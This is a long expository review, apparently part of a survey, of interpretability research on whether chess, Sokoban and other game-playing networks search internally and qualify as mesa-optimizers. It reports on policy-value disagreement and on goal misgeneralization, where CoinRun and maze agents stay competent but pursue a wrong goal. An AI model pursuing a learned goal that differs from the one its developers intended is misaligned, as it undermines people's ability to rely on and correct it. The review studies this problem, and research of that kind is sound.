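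The model got a little help from Stockfish in games it was already winning. The training data gave every forced checkmate the same 100% chance of winning, so the model rated a mate in three no higher than a mate in five. As a result, it sometimes switched between winning plans until the game ended in a draw. To prevent this, when the model's top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed it, the program played whichever of them Stockfish rated highest.

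Even without that help, the model's play is distilled from search. Stockfish produced its evaluations by searching, and the network learned to reproduce them. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a paper from the Leela project, also describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm. The largest model is still rated about 400 points below the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data.

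The model's strength doesn't show how it computes its answers. Programmers wrote the part of the program that compares moves by score. Within each evaluation, the network could be looking ahead or just combining patterns it has learned.

The effect of adding layers is weak evidence about whether a transformer searches. If it spreads a search across its layers, a deeper model has room for a longer search. Ruoss and colleagues compared small models with equal numbers of parameters and found that puzzle accuracy rose from 54.7% with 2 layers to 81.3% with 16, then slipped to 79.5% with 32. These results give little support to the idea that the search keeps getting deeper as layers are added, but they don't rule out a short search. The comparison is also noisy, because the model with 4 layers did worse than the one with 2.

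### Leela's network and the choice of puzzles

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether Leela Chess Zero's policy network looks ahead when run without its search program. The network is strong even without search, and a bot using a slightly smaller version is rated above 2,600 on Lichess. Leela's developers trained the network on MCTS results from an earlier model, so it also learned from search.

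The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. For each of the 64 squares, it keeps a separate set of activations, which are the numbers a network computes as it runs. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. At the end, the network scores each move using only the activations on the square where the piece starts and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it might also store information about later moves on the squares those moves involve.

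The researchers wanted positions that rules of thumb were unlikely to solve. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and dropped any in which a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to any of the solver's correct moves. They kept only puzzles in which Leela gave each of those moves at least 50% and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%.

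This selection makes look-ahead easier to find if it exists, but the results provide little evidence about ordinary positions. It also excludes cases where Leela finds a solution and then overrides it, and it favours sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the solver has just moved to, compared with 47% of the original set.

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Counting each player's turn as one move, the checkmate is the third move. If Leela looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, even though no piece moves to h4 until two moves later.

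### Testing whether Leela uses the third move

Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to find out which squares matter. They ran Leela on a puzzle and again on an altered board, where adding, removing or moving one piece spoiled the winning move. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but barely affected the smaller network. Then they copied the activations for one square, at one layer, from the altered run into the original run and measured how far the correct move's odds fell.

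Patching the third move's landing square at layer 10 cut the odds by a factor of about 6.5 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, cut the odds by a factor of only about 1.7, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 37%.

The researchers also traced how this information reaches the first move. One attention head in layer 12, called L12H12, often carries it from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting only that connection to zero, out of the head's 4,096, reduced a probability of 50% to 18% or less in more than 10% of puzzles. Cutting all the other connections at once did much less damage.

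Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as the rook's straight lines. Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of the square where it would land. In 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions, the correct move's odds fell at least as much as in the L12H12 example. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect.

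Finally, they trained a probe, a small model that extracts a specific fact from a network's activations. Given the first move, the probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

The probe shows that Leela represents the third move, and the other tests show that it uses this information to choose the first. This is good evidence of look-ahead in these puzzles, but not of search, because the tests follow a single line of play. Jenner and colleagues say they didn't test whether Leela compares different lines.

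Heuristics could still explain much of this. A strong human player who recognizes a standard mating pattern often knows the whole sequence at once, and Leela may have learned similar patterns from the searches it trained on. It could then represent the rook move because the pattern includes it. The test with the piece-movement heads counts against the simplest version of this explanation, since a memorized sequence shouldn't depend on where the rook can go from h4. But a network could combine patterns with general knowledge of how pieces move and still follow only one continuation.

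The evidence is also weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the opponent replies on a different square. Most effects there were similar but smaller. The exception was L12H12, where the connection between the first and third moves mattered less than all the other connections combined.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, the solver's next two turns. Leela represents both, but the seventh only faintly. A probe found the seventh move's landing square only slightly more often in Leela than in a network with random weights. The attention head L12H12 also carries information back from the fifth move and, to a small extent, from the seventh.

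Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Head L12H12 tends to respond to the same arrangement whether it occurs in moves one to three, three to five or five to seven, which suggests a reusable routine rather than a separate trick for each distance. Other results look more like a collection of special cases, which fits the heuristic view. L12H12 matters most when checkmate is near, a different head matters more in other positions, and in some types of puzzle no single head matters much.

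Cruz then tested whether Leela considers more than one line. The test required puzzles with two promising first moves, each with a probability of at least 30% and a predictable continuation. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles qualified. Patching the landing square of one line's third move often made Leela more likely to start the other line.

So Leela can represent two possible lines of play, and both can affect its choice of move. It is less clear whether Leela compares them. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 100%, so weakening the case for one move raises the probabilities of the others even if Leela never compares them. Leela might use each line only to support that line's first move. Consistent with this, L12H12 appears to process the two lines without passing information between them.

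Leela's final step, in which it gives every move a number and favours the highest, can't count as search either, because an image classifier does the same when it gives "cat" a higher number than "dog". Leela would be a mesa-optimizer only if those numbers came from scoring predicted outcomes against an objective inside the network. Neither study identifies such a score, and Cruz accepts that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

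### Sokoban networks that had no search to copy

The chess networks learned from the results of search programs, so any look-ahead inside them could be a by-product of imitation. Sokoban networks don't have this problem. In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the most studied network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in 2019. It learns from reward alone, with no planner and no model of the game. It gets 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and it loses 0.1 for every step. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries activations over from one step to the next. The standard version has three layers and runs them three times before each move.

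The DRC solves more levels if it gets extra time before its first move. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) showed the network the opening position six extra times without carrying out its moves, and its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by 4.7%. The extra time helped most on levels where putting the first box away too early would block the other boxes.

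In training, the DRC also learned to gain this computing time by sometimes walking in a circle before touching a box, even though every step lowers its reward. Giving it six extra steps of computation before its first move eliminated about 75% of these early circles. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the plan inside the network improves about 60% faster during a circle than at comparable moments in other levels.

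*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) showed that a network trained on Sokoban forms a plan and follows it. The researchers trained probes to read from the network, for each square, whether it will later push a box off that square and in which direction. Other probes did the same for the player's movements. The predicted directions form routes from boxes to targets. These routes match the network's later moves more closely as the network gets more time.

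Bush and colleagues then edited the plans in levels built with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added activations meaning "never" along the short route and activations for a direction leading into the long one. The player then took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer they edited, compared with 28% to 34% when they added random activations of similar size. Edits to a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% for random activations.

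On harder, standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues could redirect a box as intended 49% of the time. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without causing an obvious dead end. When they stopped intervening, the network usually returned to a better plan.

These edits changed the route but not the goal, so they show that the network uses a plan but not how it picks one. Bush and colleagues count a system as planning only if it also evaluates its plans by their predicted consequences. Their evidence that the network does this is a set of examples in which it abandons a blocked route for a longer one or sends a box to a different target.

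Taufeeque and colleagues were more sceptical. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC doesn't search, because they couldn't find a value attached to each plan. The extra time the DRC needed on a level also didn't match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

A network can represent a plan without being able to improve it over time. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a network with no memory, which computes everything afresh at each step. Its plans were about as easy to read as the DRC's, but more time didn't improve them. The network solved 59% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 77% for the DRC, despite having more than twice as many parameters. This fits Millidge's argument that a single pass leaves little room for search.

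### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the DRC's weights. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. The researchers call 59 of them path channels. A high number in a path channel means a box or the player will leave that square in the channel's direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

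Suppose a box has to move down and right to reach its target, and going down first is just as good as going right first. The network first activates path channels next to the box and next to the target, so the plan starts growing from both ends.

Sets of weights called plan extension kernels then extend the routes. Each time a layer runs, they copy a high number to the next square in the same direction. Weaker kernels handle turns, so a route tends to go straight until something stops it. Walls and targets contribute negative numbers that stop the route from extending past them.

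If a route hits a wall, negative numbers can spread back along it and erase it, which lets another route develop from an earlier junction. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by making the negative numbers positive when part of a plan was about to fade. This stopped the fading 85% of the time in channels that hold plans for the distant future, but only 49% of the time in channels for the next few moves, where negative numbers also have other uses.

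Finally, the network must choose between going down and going right. The channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so a direction that starts slightly stronger gets stronger still while the others fade. In a level with two equally good routes, both were visible at first, but one dominated within two steps. When the researchers removed the weights connecting the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. Other channels turn the chosen route into movements for the player and select the next move.

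Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main structures in four more networks that they trained from different random starting weights.

### What scores the competing plans

Where routes separate, the network picks the direction with the strongest activation. Targets raise these activations and obstacles lower them. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations to a Q function, which estimates the future reward from taking a particular action in a particular situation.

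Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a proper Q function would give a shorter route a higher value, but the activations are no stronger for shorter routes. The network usually takes the shorter route anyway, because that route connects the box to the target first. If a route grows by one square from each end per round, it closes a gap of 7 squares in 4 rounds and a gap of 13 squares in 7.

Similarly, ants can settle on the shorter of two trails without any ant measuring either one. They complete the shorter trail sooner, so scent builds up on it faster.

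Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed this with a level that had one route of length 7 and another of length 13. They filled in all but two squares of each route in the network's memory. The network chose the longer route, which gives about 0.6 less reward, because that route's activations arrived more strongly. When they left out three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter, it chose the shorter one. The network therefore favours the route that connects sooner and more strongly, which is normally the shorter one.

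The DRC also has a value head, but it doesn't seem to choose the plan. The researchers think it probably counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, the DRC computes its value from the plan, whereas in AlphaZero the value head's scores shape the plan.

### Whether the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the DRC is a mesa-optimizer. They argue that it plans internally using a learned value function, and that this value function differs from the reward because it ignores the penalty for each step.

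There is strong evidence that the DRC network searches internally. It generates partial plans, drops those that fail and chooses between competing plans using numbers it has computed. This method also works outside its training conditions. The network trained only on 10×10 grids, but after researchers strengthened the weights that maintain and extend its plans, it solved a level on a 40×40 grid.

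The evidence that the network represents an objective is weaker. An activation measures how strongly the network favours one direction on one square. Taufeeque and colleagues don't identify any number that measures the quality of a whole plan, such as sending one box to the left target and another to the right. The preference for short routes comes from the speed at which routes grow, not from a score.

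Some of the network's failures also suggest that it lacks an overall score. In one level, it keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target. In others, moving the player by one square changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

Describing the DRC's whole mechanism as a few local rules (extend a route, stop at walls, erase dead ends and keep the strongest direction) doesn't show that the network uses heuristics instead of search, because MCTS is also made of simple rules. A more important difference between the DRC and AlphaZero is that some of the DRC's preferences are built into the weights that grow the routes, so changing those preferences would mean changing the search. A programmer can change what AlphaZero counts as a win and leave its search alone.

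The DRC is therefore much closer to being a mesa-optimizer than studies have shown Leela to be. Whether it qualifies depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represented" in the definition by Hubinger and colleagues. It qualifies if the numbers that determine each local choice count as an explicitly represented objective, but not if the definition requires a separate score for complete plans.

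It also isn't clear how common this kind of search is. The DRC's memory is laid out like the board, so repeatedly updating neighbouring squares is a natural way to extend a path. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that a transformer, or a network trained on another game, might learn a very different algorithm.

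## When the policy and the value estimate in one network disagree

The policy head and value head of a network like Leela's can favour different moves, which makes it harder to look for an objective inside the network. Both heads learned from the same self-play games, so one might expect them to agree if training gave the network a single objective.

In the tests by Ruoss and colleagues, AlphaZero's policy head solved 56.1% of chess puzzles by itself and its value head solved 82.0%. For Leela, the figures were 88.6% and 95.9%. The comparison favours the value head because it evaluates the position after every legal move, whereas the policy head receives only the current position.

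Disagreements between the two outputs have at least three possible explanations:

- The network has two objectives, and each output follows a different one.
- The network has one objective, which is to win, and both outputs approximate what winning requires, with errors.
- The policy has no objective, only habits, which are responses to familiar patterns that worked in training.

### Puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong

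Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek found that Leela can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, posted 2025, revised November 2026).

Leela's policy head is normally applied to the activations only after the last of the network's 15 layers. Sandmann and colleagues applied it earlier, using a version of the logit lens, to get a full set of move probabilities for every layer. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero but kept the rescaling that those layers apply, so that the activations were in a form the policy head could use. Moves from the middle layers are weak, with a rating of about 1,000 to 1,080. The second-to-last layer reaches 1,670 and the full network 2,268.

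In 8,648 puzzles, the solution was the top move at an earlier layer, but the full network ranked a different move first. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles", and in some of them the solution is an immediate checkmate. Forgotten puzzles are fairly rare, as the study's results imply there were about 450 in a general sample of 10,000.

The researchers then repeated the look-ahead tests of Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten puzzles, and the look-ahead worked much as usual. A probe predicted the third move from the activations with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solves. In one puzzle, the full network gave the winning move a probability of 5.8%. Cutting the single connection that carries information back from the third move lowered this to 1.0%, so the look-ahead was still supporting the right move, but something else outweighed it.

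It is less certain that look-ahead found the solution in the first place. Leela's early and middle layers favour attacking moves, and 98.3% of the solutions start with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a layer could pick the right move just by favouring attacks. Reading a move from many layers also makes it more likely that at least one is right by chance.

Sandmann and colleagues checked this in 2,068 forgotten puzzles where look-ahead was present and the second-to-last layer still ranked the solution first. Cutting the connection displaced the solution from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the other connections in the same attention head. Also cutting a similar connection in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%. These figures are minimums because the information may also travel by other paths, but the experiment directly showed that the early solution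 depended on look-ahead only in fewer than half of the puzzles.

### The late shift towards safe play

To find out what overrides the solutions, the researchers measured how each layer's preferred moves change a position. They scored features such as king safety and threats with formulas from Stockfish 8, an old version of the engine whose programmers wrote its evaluation by hand. Leela's late layers put more weight on protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats, and less on attacking. In 68.3% of forgotten puzzles, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move.

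They then tried to reverse the shift by steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the network's activations as it runs. They calculated the direction in the activations that makes the network favour moves that reduce the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way at the second-to-last layer. Using a setting chosen on other puzzles, this recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In the general sample, the steered network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had been getting right before. Steering in random directions helped much less.

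This is good evidence that a preference for safe play causes many of the failures. But steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so it does more than uncover solutions the network had already found. This is probably because puzzles reward aggression in general. The researchers tested whether their measures of safety were just proxies for captures, checks and sacrifices. The link between the measures and such moves explained part of the effect, but steering against the concern with threats worked better than that link predicted.

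### What the value head and the training target favoured

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value head rates the position after the correct move more highly. But the policy head has to choose from the position before the move, and the value head doesn't predict a win from there either. The result therefore doesn't show that the policy head is failing to use an answer the value head has already found.

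| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 8,648 | 23,601 |
| Value head's win probability before the move | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Value head's win probability after the correct move | 75.6% | 88.6% |
| Average share of training-search visits on the correct move | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Policy loss at the second-to-last layer | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Policy loss at the final layer | 2.22 | 0.52 |

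The value head's low estimate fits the moves that the policy would make. If *π(m|s)* is the probability that the policy gives move *m* in position *s*, and *s·m* is the position after that move, then a value function that describes the policy's own play should satisfy

$$V(s) = \sum_m \pi(m\mid s)\,V(s\cdot m)$$

with all values taken from the same player's side. On forgotten puzzles, the left side gives a 21.6% chance of winning and the right side 23.0%. More than half of the 23.0% comes from the correct move, which the policy plays only 16.9% of the time.

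The policy and value heads are therefore consistent with each other, but this doesn't prove that they share an objective. A value head trained on an overcautious player's games would also learn to predict that player's results accurately.

The check on the training target is more informative. Leela's policy learns to imitate search, so Sandmann and colleagues ran the original training search on every puzzle to see whether it favored the safe move. The correct move received the most visits on 99.4% of forgotten puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the policy toward the solution, but they most likely never came up.

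The loss figures in the table may explain why training left the override in place. A lower loss means a closer match to the search's visit shares. The final layer raises the loss by about 0.5 on forgotten puzzles and lowers it by about 0.5 on solved ones, so it lowers the average loss over a mixture of the two unless roughly half or more are forgotten. The general sample contains about twenty solved puzzles for every forgotten one. Because training minimizes the average loss, it would tend to keep a layer that usually helps.

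### Contradictions in small games

In games small enough to solve, researchers can compare the value head's estimates with the true values. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, a 4×4 version of it, and Connect Four. On ordinary tic-tac-toe, the program soon played perfectly, but its value head was badly wrong about many positions. In some, the policy picked a winning move while the value head predicted a loss. The errors were largest in positions the program had rarely or never visited during training.

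AlphaZero's loss function allows this, because nothing in it penalizes contradictions between the policy and the value. To measure the contradictions, Grupen and colleagues turn the value head into a policy of its own:

$$\pi_v(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{v(s_a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s_b)}}$$

where *s_a* is the position after move *a* and *v* is its value for the player choosing the move. They then calculate the KL divergence between the search's visit shares π_p and this value-based policy, KL(π_p, π_v). A larger number means more disagreement.

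Their remedy, VISA-VIS, changes training in two ways. The program sometimes chooses its move from π_v instead of the visit shares. It also adds rotated, reflected or colour-swapped copies of positions to its training data, picking the copy whose value estimate differs most from the original's. Across all tic-tac-toe positions, VISA-VIS cut the disagreement by about half. It also cut the average value error on poorly covered positions from 1.44 to 0.64, where the error is the squared difference from the true result and can be at most 4.

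For the larger games, the researchers made a trained AlphaZero play its least favoured moves, which led to strange endgames. They collected the endgames where its value estimates were badly wrong.

| Game | Positions collected | Value error, before and after | Disagreement, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe | 10,241 | 2.63 → 1.20 | 1.41 → 0.33 |
| Connect Four | 52,768 | 2.36 → 1.29 | 0.98 → 0.43 |

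These results flatter the remedy somewhat, because the researchers chose the positions for AlphaZero's mistakes, and another program would probably make different ones.

The errors in the value head are real, but the disagreement score overstates how often the two outputs contradict each other. Values only run from −1 to 1, so π_v can never be very confident. In a Connect Four position with one winning move and six losing ones, π_v gives the winning move a probability of only 55% even with perfect values, and a search that always plays that move gets a disagreement score of 0.59. A search that settles on one of two equally good moves also counts as disagreeing. These effects may explain why a version of AlphaZero that trained from random positions had nearly perfect values but a worse disagreement score than the ordinary version.

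### Agents that learn the wrong goal

The best-known case of two outputs learning different things comes from systems without search. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO on simple video games. Researchers call the policy in such systems the actor and the value function the critic. Goal misgeneralization means an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

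In CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. In a maze game where the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent still went to that corner when the cheese was moved. Another agent, which had learned to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

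The researchers then examined the critic in CoinRun. It gave high values to scenes near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there. Instead, the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The actor had learned something like "move right", while the critic had learned something like "reward comes at the wall", and neither had learned to value the coin.

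Reaching the coin ended the level, so the training data for both the policy and the critic included nothing from beyond the wall. The critic's estimate is a prediction of reward, and a PPO agent does not use it to choose moves after training. The experiment shows that the two outputs generalize differently, but not that the agent has two objectives.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) suggests why this happens. In its example, an inspector on an assembly line accepts good parts and rejects defective ones. To act well, the inspector only has to recognize whether the current part is defective, but predicting the total reward also requires knowing how many parts are still to come. When the actor and critic had separate networks, the critic's features contained 35% more information about which training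 level the agent was in than shared features did, and the actor's contained 20% less. A critic that relies on details of particular levels may well fail differently from its actor on a new level.

Forcing the two closer together can also hurt learning. In experiments on 9×9 Go, *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a network with a single output for both the policy and the action values learned much worse than one with separate heads.

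Later work on misgeneralization suggests that an agent may not have a single wrong goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined one of the maze agents and found that it sometimes heads for the corner and sometimes for the cheese. Several of its channels track where the cheese is, even though the agent often ignores it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly describes an agent's goal by how often it picks one object over another.

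More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of CoinRun's training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that agents trained to near-maximum average reward can still learn the wrong goal, because failure in rare levels barely affects the average. In theory, training that minimizes the largest shortfall from the best possible reward avoids this. In practice, methods based on it were more robust, though not perfect.

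An agent's internal state gives little warning of the problem. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help. Agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask asked only after they had made mistakes.

### Which explanation fits

If the disagreements come from errors in pursuing one objective, they should occur mostly where training data is sparse, and better data or more computation should reduce them. Grupen's value errors fit this pattern, as does most of what happens in Leela's forgotten puzzles. If the disagreements come from two different objectives, they should persist even in positions where both outputs have had plenty of training, and none of these studies found that.

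Leela's errors lean towards safety. This could suggest a second objective, or just a rule of thumb that is right on average, since such a rule also errs in one direction. Better evidence for a second objective would be the network finding new ways to stay safe in positions where its usual safe moves don't work. The maze agent does something comparable when it finds its way to the corner through mazes it has never seen. That is hard to explain as a fixed habit, whereas running right in CoinRun is much easier to explain that way.

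Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of whether a path fits better with an agent pursuing some reward or with a fixed set of responses. In a small grid world, a path toward the goal's old location was about 8 million times more likely for an agent pursuing a reward than for one with a fixed set of responses. The test only covers behaviour, though, and the researchers say their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

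Psychologists distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit by changing what an outcome is worth. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food, they make the food unappealing. If the rat still presses the lever, the pressing may be a habit. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, argue that a researcher must also show that a particular cue triggers the response. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that goal-directed behaviour can look like habit if the outcome doesn't lose enough of its value.

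The same warning applies to game-playing networks. Under the edited rule that counts checkmate as a loss, Leela's raw policy would keep giving checkmate, but this would not show that the policy has no objective, because its input doesn't include the rule change. A fair test would train a network on several scoring rules, include the current rule in its input, and check whether it adapts to a new rule without more training.

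The best explanation so far for Leela is that it has one objective and makes errors, as long as "objective" means what training selected for. The errors look like habits, because a general preference for safe moves outweighs the solution in a particular position. The two explanations are compatible, since training can approximate good play by building up habits, and neither requires the policy to represent winning as a goal.

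### What search does to the disagreement

A value estimate acts as an objective only if something uses it to make choices, as the search does in AlphaZero and Leela. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that replacing AlphaZero's value head with a random function would make its play almost random, while giving every move the same prior would weaken its play only somewhat.

With enough search, Leela plays the correct first move in nearly all the forgotten puzzles, because the value head usually gives the winning line a high value once the search explores it. Sandmann and colleagues ran the engine with its normal policy and with the policy from the second-to-last layer.

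| Search budget (nodes) | Solved with the normal policy | Solved with the second-to-last layer's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The override therefore slows the full engine down but rarely stops it from finding the solution, so someone who only watches the engine play would hardly notice it. Grupen and colleagues make the same point about AlphaZero, whose search can play a small game perfectly while its network makes large errors. When a policy runs without search, nothing corrects its errors before it moves.

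Search can correct the policy only where the value head evaluates the following positions correctly. In 49 of the forgotten puzzles, even the training search did not favour the solution, mostly because the value head rated the position after the correct move as lost and the search made few visits to it. KataGo's failure to recognise the ring attack is a much larger case of the same problem.

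## What a model learns from search written out as text

AlphaZero's search can correct a bad first choice by its policy, but a language model that answers without a search program has no external process to do this. Researchers have tried to teach language models to search on their own by training them on searches written out as text, including the dead ends.

A model trained this way might learn how to search. It might also learn the evaluator that guided the original search, which would give it an objective copied from another program. Or it might learn to write text that looks like a search while finding its answers some other way.

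### Training on dead ends

In the game Countdown, the player combines a few numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) had simple programs attempt 500,000 four-number problems using 12 search strategies. They recorded each attempt as text, including the options the program tried and its returns to earlier points. Only 57% of the attempts found a solution.

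A language model with 250 million parameters, trained from scratch on searches written out as text, solved 51.3% of new problems. An identical model trained only on the optimal path for each problem solved 25.7%, even though its training data contained 500,000 correct solutions and the first model's contained 285,000.

In one sample trace, the search starts with 74, 24, 36 and 44 and has to reach 18. It tries five first steps, such as 74 − 44, which leaves 24, 36 and 30. It then tries further steps from each of the five results in turn. Finally, it goes back to a pair it found under the first step, 30 and 12, and subtracts to get 18.

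The programs ranked their options by a score, but Gandhi and colleagues deliberately left the scores out of the text. One such score is the distance between the target and the sum of the remaining numbers. In the sample trace, the program visits the five results from smallest distance to largest (72, 88, 88, 112 and 112). A model that learns to predict this order can therefore learn some of the evaluator without seeing the scores.

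The model didn't settle on one strategy from its training data. On average, it shared at most 57% of the states it visited with any single strategy. Three rounds of STaR's filter-and-retrain method then added about 5 percentage points to its accuracy. A reinforcement learning method that rewarded correct and short searches added about 6. The improved models solved roughly 36% of a set of problems that the original programs had failed to solve when generating the training data. They also solved about 4% of a harder set that none of the 12 strategies could solve, which is a small share but shows that a model can get beyond the searches it copied.

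In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained a model on written traces of the search algorithm A\*, which always continues from the position with the lowest sum of the cost so far and the estimated remaining cost. The traces gave both numbers at every step. They then repeatedly trained the model on its own shorter traces, keeping only those that still ended in an optimal plan. The resulting model, Searchformer, found optimal plans for 93.7% of Sokoban puzzles with traces 26.8% shorter than A\*'s. It was no longer imitating A\*, because the later training favoured short traces over ones that followed A\* faithfully.

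In *ASTRO*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did something similar for mathematics in ordinary English. They ran MCTS over the steps of a solution and scored each step by how many of 16 attempts to finish from there got the right answer. They then rewrote the search trees as prose, turning the evaluator's scores into verbal judgments. After some high-scoring steps, they included a check of whether the solution is right so far, with the conclusion that it seems to be. Where the search had reached a wrong answer, they included an expression of doubt and a return to an earlier step.

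After this training and a round of reinforcement learning, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters improved from 65.8% to 81.8% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A control model reached 79.8% with the same problems, solutions from the same search trees and the same reinforcement learning, but its solutions contained no doubts or backtracking. On two other benchmarks, the model trained on written search scored 3 to 4 points higher than the control. Most of the improvement evidently came from good solutions and reinforcement learning.

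### One network as rulebook, evaluator and player

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) compares search run by a separate program with search that the model itself writes out as text. The model, a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer, was trained on text records of chess, Connect Four, Hex and a chess variant with shuffled starting positions.

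The model acts as a world model by writing the position that follows from a given move, as a value function by listing the legal moves with a value for each, and as a policy by naming the best move. Even on randomly generated chess positions unlike any in normal play, it got the legal moves and the next position right more than 99% of the time.

The chess values come from Stockfish, which measures an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Schultz and colleagues converted an advantage of *c* centipawns to a chance of winning with

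$$\text{win probability} = \frac{100\%}{1+e^{-0.00368\,c}}$$

A one-pawn lead gives a win probability of 59%, and a three-pawn lead gives 75%. Each of the range's 64 bands has its own token, so the model evaluates a move by predicting one token.

The external search runs the chess model inside an MCTS program much like AlphaZero's. The search derives its priors from the model's move values, giving more probability to moves with higher values, and scores a position by the highest value among its moves. Because the prior and the evaluator both use these values, they can't learn different things, unlike Leela's two heads. The model also supplies the legal moves, the new positions and the final results, so changing the rule for who wins would require retraining the network, as with MuZero.

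| Player | Estimated chess rating |
|---|---|
| Model without search | 2,923 |
| With 100 simulations | 2,988 |
| With 500 simulations | 3,131 |
| With 2,000 simulations | 3,209 |
| Stockfish at its highest level | 3,474 |

Schultz and colleagues warn that the ratings of the searching versions aren't accurate, because the scale comes from fast games that those versions are too slow to play. The rating gaps within their own tournament are more reliable. Searching with 2,000 simulations added 340 rating points there, so the searching version should score about 88% against the same model without search. AlphaZero gained more than that from 400 simulations in the tournament by Ruoss and colleagues. This may be because the model from Schultz and colleagues starts out with a value for every legal move, distilled from Stockfish's searches.

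### A search tree that the model writes

For the internal search, Schultz and colleagues fine-tuned the same network on minimax trees written out as text. They built each tree by expanding the best few moves in a position, then the best few replies, and so on for up to three levels, using scores from Stockfish. The prompt specifies how broad and deep the tree should be, and the model writes it without an outside program.

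In one example, the prompt asks the model to consider its three best moves and search one level further. The model first writes values for the legal moves, and a move to d6 gets the highest. It then writes the position after each of its top three moves and evaluates the opponent's replies. When each move is scored by the opponent's best reply, a capture on g6 comes out highest, so the model switches to that capture, which is the only winning move in the position.

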